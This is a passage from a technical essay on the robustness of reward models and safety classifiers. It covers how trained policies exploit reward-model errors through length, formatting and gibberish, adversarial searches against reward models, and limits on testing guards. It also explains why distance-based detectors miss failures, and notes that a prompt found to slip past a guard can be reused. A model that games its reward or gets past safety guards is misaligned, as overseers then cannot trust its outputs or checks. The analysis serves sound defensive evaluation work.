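| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The gains are large where the reward model is small and probably weak, but mostly within the noise for the largest policies. The method takes almost no extra time per step. It still needs a KL penalty, because with a very weak one quality collapsed as it did under unmodified training. Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every method using the stronger model's judgments. A developer without such a model couldn't do this, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

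### What each method perturbs

Both 2026 methods talk about robustness to small changes, but neither of them changes a text.

| Procedure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording tests | The answer's wording | The reward model |
| Adv-RM's search | The whole answer, which need not resemble any other | The reward model |
| Gradient regularisation | The policy's parameters | The reward model |
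| Advantage-sign method | The weights of the reward model's last layer | The answer and its hidden state |

The formula for $\Delta$ takes the hidden state as given, but a paraphrase changes the hidden state, so an answer can have a large $\Delta$ while a paraphrase of it gets a very different reward. Ono and colleagues call $\Delta$ a certified radius, a term from randomised smoothing, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward is stable when an answer is reworded. They found that its rank correlation with how often the sign survived noise was 0.72 for noise in all the reward model's parameters and 0.67 for noise in the input embeddings. These results are encouraging, but a paraphrase is a much larger and less random change than such noise.

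### Narrow regions or broad tastes?

The calculations with one flawed answer in a thousand assume that errors are rare, but much of what developers see when training goes wrong doesn't fit that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. If a reward model overrates length everywhere, there may be no small region of error to find. This is a serious objection, because a reward model that strongly favors length could still do well on a flip-rate test or a search near one input.

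The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured doesn't show whether the policy had found rare errors in the reward model. A policy that first learned to answer better and then started to pad its answers would produce the same curve.

Some evidence clearly favours the view that policies exploit a reward model's broad preferences rather than isolated errors. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for too long on a proxy reward model, only 1.3% of its answers to test prompts were both overrated by the proxy and among the worst 5% by the gold reward. Most answers were still good but had quirks such as excessive formatting. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Policies trained on them reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in reward came from style. The paper's searches also found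 flat plateaus of wrongly high reward, which gradient regularisation can't handle.

Other reward model errors are much odder than favoring long answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists both wordy, confident answers and repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger flaws in the reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) similarly separates shortcuts that involve meaning from meaningless inputs. The rising gradient norm in the mathematics experiment is weaker evidence for narrow regions than it looks, because it measures steepness in the policy's parameters, not in the space of answers.

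Comparing independently trained reward models helps tell the two apart. Suppose one of five models wrongly adds 10 to an answer's reward and the others add nothing. Averaging the five reduces the error from 10 to 2. If all five add 2 for length, the average error is still 2. The five networks' success in the two-room grid therefore suggests that the errors in that task were accidental. For language models, Ono and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that policies still exploit features that every reward model in a group overrates.

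The weaknesses Adv-RM found were specific to one reward model, as accidents would be, but a single policy could exploit them on most prompts, as it could a general preference. Any answer can omit punctuation, for example. Training may typically find weaknesses like these, because a policy has to learn a habit that raises the reward across many prompts. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answer for each prompt separately, so isolated errors that share no pattern should matter more there, especially when $n$ is large.

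The most direct test would be to reword the answers that a trained policy exploits, keeping their length and format, and score them again. If the rewards stay high, the reward model has a broad bias toward some feature, and the developer needs different training data or a correction for that feature. If the rewards drop sharply, the policy has found a narrow region, and averaging over rewordings or over several reward models should help.

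## When does the verdict on one input tell us about a similar one?

Developers can test only a tiny share of the inputs that a safety classifier or reward model will meet, so they have to reason from the tested inputs to the rest. They usually argue that the model judged one input correctly, that another input is close to it, and that the model will therefore judge the other one correctly too. This argument needs three premises:

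- The distance tracks what matters, so two inputs that are close together deserve the same verdict.
- The model is smooth at that scale, so its score changes little between the two inputs.
- The tested inputs are dense enough that every new input has a tested one nearby.

Let $m/L$ be the safe radius around a tested input, which is the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant. Suppose that people would give the same verdict to everything within a distance $s$. The model is then right about every input within

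$$r = \min\left(\frac{m}{L},\, s\right)$$

If the safe radius is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1, the verdict is sure to be right only up to a distance of 0.1, so the testers would need a tested input within 0.1 of every input they care about.

### Does the distance track what matters?

Every common measure of distance is wrong for some pairs, such as the two sentences about tablets that differ only by "not". Distance is also less useful in spaces with many dimensions, because unrelated inputs all tend to be about equally far apart.

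In a cube with 1,000 dimensions and sides of length 1, the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 in each dimension, so the typical distance between them is $\sqrt{1{,}000/6} \approx 12.9$. The standard deviation of this distance is only 0.24. Among a million random points, the nearest to a given point is about 11.8 away and the farthest about 14.0, so knowing which one is nearest is almost useless.

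In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this result. Let $D$ be the distance from a query point to a random data point, and $p$ any positive constant. If

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right) \to 0$$

as the number of dimensions grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. For the cube and $p = 2$, this variance is $1.4/d$ in $d$ dimensions, so the condition holds. The team also simulated a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

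Distances stay informative when the condition fails, as it does when all 1,000 coordinates of a point are equal. The points then lie on a diagonal line, and the variance is 1.4 regardless of the number of dimensions. Distances also stay informative when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them, as a near-copy does. If someone shifts every coordinate of a point in the cube by a random amount of up to 0.1, the new point is only about 1.8 from the original, while the nearest of a million unrelated points is 11.8 away. A tester can therefore still recognise a near-copy of a tested input. But if a new input is not a near-copy of any tested input, the nearest one may be hardly more relevant than the others.

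The theorem doesn't show that classification by proximity stops working in high-dimensional spaces, because real data need not meet its condition. Some writers, including Levin (2026) in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, draw this much stronger conclusion. Beyer and colleagues also tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarise its colours. For 85% of queries, more than half of the images were over three times as far away as the nearest one. They considered this contrast much weaker than intuition suggests, but it is far stronger than in the random cube.

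The choice of norm matters too. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) studies relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest distance. Relative contrast shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for every norm the paper analyses, but it is larger for the $L_1$ norm, which sums the absolute changes, than for the $L_2$ norm. By the paper's formula for two random points, the $L_1$ norm in 1,000 dimensions has the same contrast as the $L_2$ norm in 600. This gain is modest, and more contrast between random points doesn't make distance track meaning. If adding the word "not" barely changes an embedding, switching norms won't fix that.

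### Is the model smooth at that scale?

Certificates prove that the verdict stays the same around one input, but only for small changes of a fixed kind. Paraphrase tests measure how often it stays the same on average when inputs are reworded. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the largest model got 98% of the reworded questions right when it had been right on the original, but only 18% when it had been wrong. A correct answer to one version was therefore strong evidence that the model would also get the other right.

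This evidence holds for paraphrases that nobody selected for causing errors. Deliberate searches reversed many of the rankings that reward models had got right.

We also can't infer much about a model's smoothness at a larger scale from its smoothness at a smaller one. In the FinBERT experiment, even the closest real paraphrases were too far from the original for the linear approximation to hold, so a tester who checked only tiny changes would have learned almost nothing about the effect of rewording.

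### Are the tested inputs dense enough?

Suppose the testers divide a cube with sides of length 1 into cells with sides of length 0.1 and test one input in each cell. Each side of the cube has 10 cells, so they need $10^d$ tests in $d$ dimensions. This is 100 tests in two dimensions, a million in six and $10^{20}$ in 20. At a billion tests per second, the 20-dimensional grid would take about 3,200 years.

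The grid also covers the space less well as dimensions are added. If the tested input is at the centre of its cell, the corners are $0.05\sqrt{d}$ away in $d$ dimensions. That is 0.07 in two dimensions but 0.5 in 100, five times the intended spacing of 0.1.

A smoother model needs fewer tests. If the model's verdicts and people's verdicts were both stable over twice the distance, tests could be twice as far apart, and the number needed would fall by a factor of $2^d$, for example from a million to 15,625 in six dimensions. Knowing the form of the model would help even more. A tester who knew that a score was linear could calculate it everywhere from $d + 1$ well-chosen tests. So many tests are needed because the tester assumes only that the model is smooth over short distances, and for a large guard model nobody knows much more than that.

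### Inside or outside the training data

A common rule of thumb is that a model is reliable when it interpolates between its training examples and unreliable when it extrapolates beyond them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this rule with a precise definition, in which a model interpolates on inputs inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates on all others. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

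For points spread evenly in a ball, they cite a theorem from 1988 by which a new point almost surely lies outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This is about 11 trillion examples in 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that so many are needed because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume lies within 1% of the radius from the surface. If there are more dimensions than examples, the hull is flat, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that checking whether a point lies inside it is useless.

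Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took each image's embedding from a trained image network and kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 numbers. The table shows the percentage of test images that fall inside the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR photographs | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 90 | 26 | 1 |

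Image classifiers still do very well on these test sets, so the team concludes that lying outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance. One reason is that the hull is a poor measure of similarity. Suppose a pixel's highest brightness in any training image is 0.90. If we copy an image where it is 0.90 and raise it to 0.91, the copy lies outside the hull, although nobody could tell it from the original.

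Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on the coordinates used. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer to between 2 and 16. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier about as accurate as before. In that compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

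The two results are compatible because data can lie on a curved surface. If the training set consists of the two ends of a semicircle, a new point halfway along the arc is between them along the arc but outside their hull, which is the straight line joining them. However, Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that even for data on a single curve, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through.

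Bonnasse-Gahot also found that when images were compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images were outside the hull, but being outside it predicted errors poorly. Distance to the nearest training image predicted them better, and in nearly all his experiments the classifier was more accurate on images closer to the training set. This is direct evidence for the similarity argument, although it is an average over ordinary test images and small networks.

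### How many directions do real inputs vary in?

The number of tests required depends on the number of dimensions, so it matters how many directions real inputs actually vary in. This number is called the intrinsic dimension. Researchers estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If a point has $N_1$ neighbours within a distance $t_1$ and $N_2$ within $t_2$, the estimate is

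$$\frac{\log(N_2/N_1)}{\log(t_2/t_1)}$$

With 5 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2, it is $\log 8/\log 2 = 3$.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used a refined version of this method. An ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, but the estimated intrinsic dimension of the collection was 26 to 43. For MNIST it was 7 to 13. Classifiers trained on computer-generated pictures of dogs needed more examples to reach the same accuracy when the set of pictures had a higher intrinsic dimension, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference.

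A low intrinsic dimension makes distances more informative and greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but even 26 dimensions are far too many for testers to cover closely. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 would take $10^{26}$ tests. ImageNet's training set has about a million images, which would give fewer than two points per direction if arranged in a grid, since $10^{6/26} \approx 1.7$.

*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) provides the most relevant measurement for text. It used a language model to write 3,000 variations of one medical text and estimated the intrinsic dimension of their embeddings. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 32, depending on the language model and how randomly it chose words, while each embedding contained 768 numbers. Covering such a neighbourhood with two variations per direction would take 16 variations in 4 dimensions,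 about a million in 20 and about four billion in 32. The FinBERT experiment typically had only 35 paraphrases per sentence.

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of the token embeddings within individual texts. They found values of about 5 to 15, with scientific writing at the low end and fiction at the high end. Because each value describes a single text, it doesn't show how many directions separate one user's prompt from another's.

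The estimates may also be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators fall further below the true intrinsic dimension as it rises. They also prove that the true dimension can't grow from one layer to the next in a network with a finite Lipschitz constant, which most networks have. Yet the estimates typically rise in the early layers, including those of three language models they tested, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even approximately.

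An estimate of dimension can rise when a layer stretches a direction in which the data hardly vary. For example, a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide has two dimensions, but it looks like a line at distances of 0.1. If a layer stretches its width a thousandfold, the estimate rises from one to two, although the true dimension was always two. This would be a problem for a tester, because a direction in which inputs hardly vary may still have a large effect on the score.

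Distances can be uninformative even when the dimension is low. Beyer and colleagues give the example of points at the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Like texts, these are separate points, so their dimension is 0, yet the distances between them are even less informative than those between points spread through the cube.

Even a correct estimate describes only the directions in which ordinary data vary. An adversarial search can also move an input in directions the training examples don't cover.

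### What testing shows without similarity

Testers can do without all three premises if they draw test inputs at random from the inputs the model will actually meet. If the model is wrong on a share $p$ of these inputs, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

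$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so it applies equally to digits and long documents. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and the testers need to know the right verdict for each one.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test sample. Suppose a guard fails on every request in a certain dialect, and such requests make up 0.05% of the traffic. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of containing none of them, so the guard could pass the test without a failure. If the dialect's share of the traffic later grows to 10%, the guard's failure rate rises to 10% too. The bound also stops applying when the developer retrains the guard or changes the embedding model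 that supplies its input. Guarantees against attacks have a similar limit. Zhao notes that the attacks they assume need not correspond to natural changes in the data.

The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 requests and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 tests, but a guard that treats all versions of a request alike has effectively been tested only 100 times. The bound is then 3%, not 0.1%. Testers learn less from testing similar inputs when the verdict on one already helps predict the verdicts on the others.

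Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A guard with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such guards on separate samples of the same size and reports only the best result, there is a 64% chance that the reported result shows no failures.

Finally, the bound doesn't protect against inputs chosen to defeat the guard. A failure rate of 0.1% is an average over all traffic, and on any particular prompt the guard is either right or wrong, apart from noise. Someone who finds one prompt that gets past the guard can send it a thousand times and succeed nearly every time.

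Testers can also measure stability by drawing 3,000 real messages at random, rewording each one once by a fixed procedure and comparing the verdicts. If none change, then at most about 0.1% of such messages change their verdict under that procedure, though other procedures might give a different result. The rewording must preserve the meaning, but the test needs no distance measure or smoothness assumption.

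### Why detectors miss failures close to the training data

Some developers add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person or another model can check them. A simple version flags an input if its distance to the nearest training example exceeds a threshold. Bonnasse-Gahot found that errors are more common far from the training data, which supports this approach.

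Most of a guard's failures can still occur on inputs close to its training data. Suppose a detector flags the 5% of inputs farthest from that data, and the guard is wrong on 10% of those but only 1% of the rest. Failures on flagged inputs then make up 0.5% of all traffic, and failures on unflagged inputs make up 0.95%. The detector misses about two thirds of the failures, even though the guard is ten times as likely to fail on a flagged input.

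Deliberately chosen failures are even harder to detect. In the sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, errors were much closer to ordinary points than ordinary points were to each other. If 10,000 random points were the training data, a detector would need a distance threshold of about 1.3 to let typical new points through. An error found by moving 0.18 from a training example, the average distance to an error, would be much closer to the training data than any ordinary new point. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that error would flag almost all ordinary inputs.

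A detector that measures distance from training examples in the guard's own hidden state can repeat the guard's mistakes. If formal wording makes a guard treat a harmful request as harmless, the request's hidden state may lie among those of the harmless training examples, so the distance is small because of the guard's error. Detectors are more useful against inputs that are themselves unusual, such as the gibberish that some reward models score too highly.
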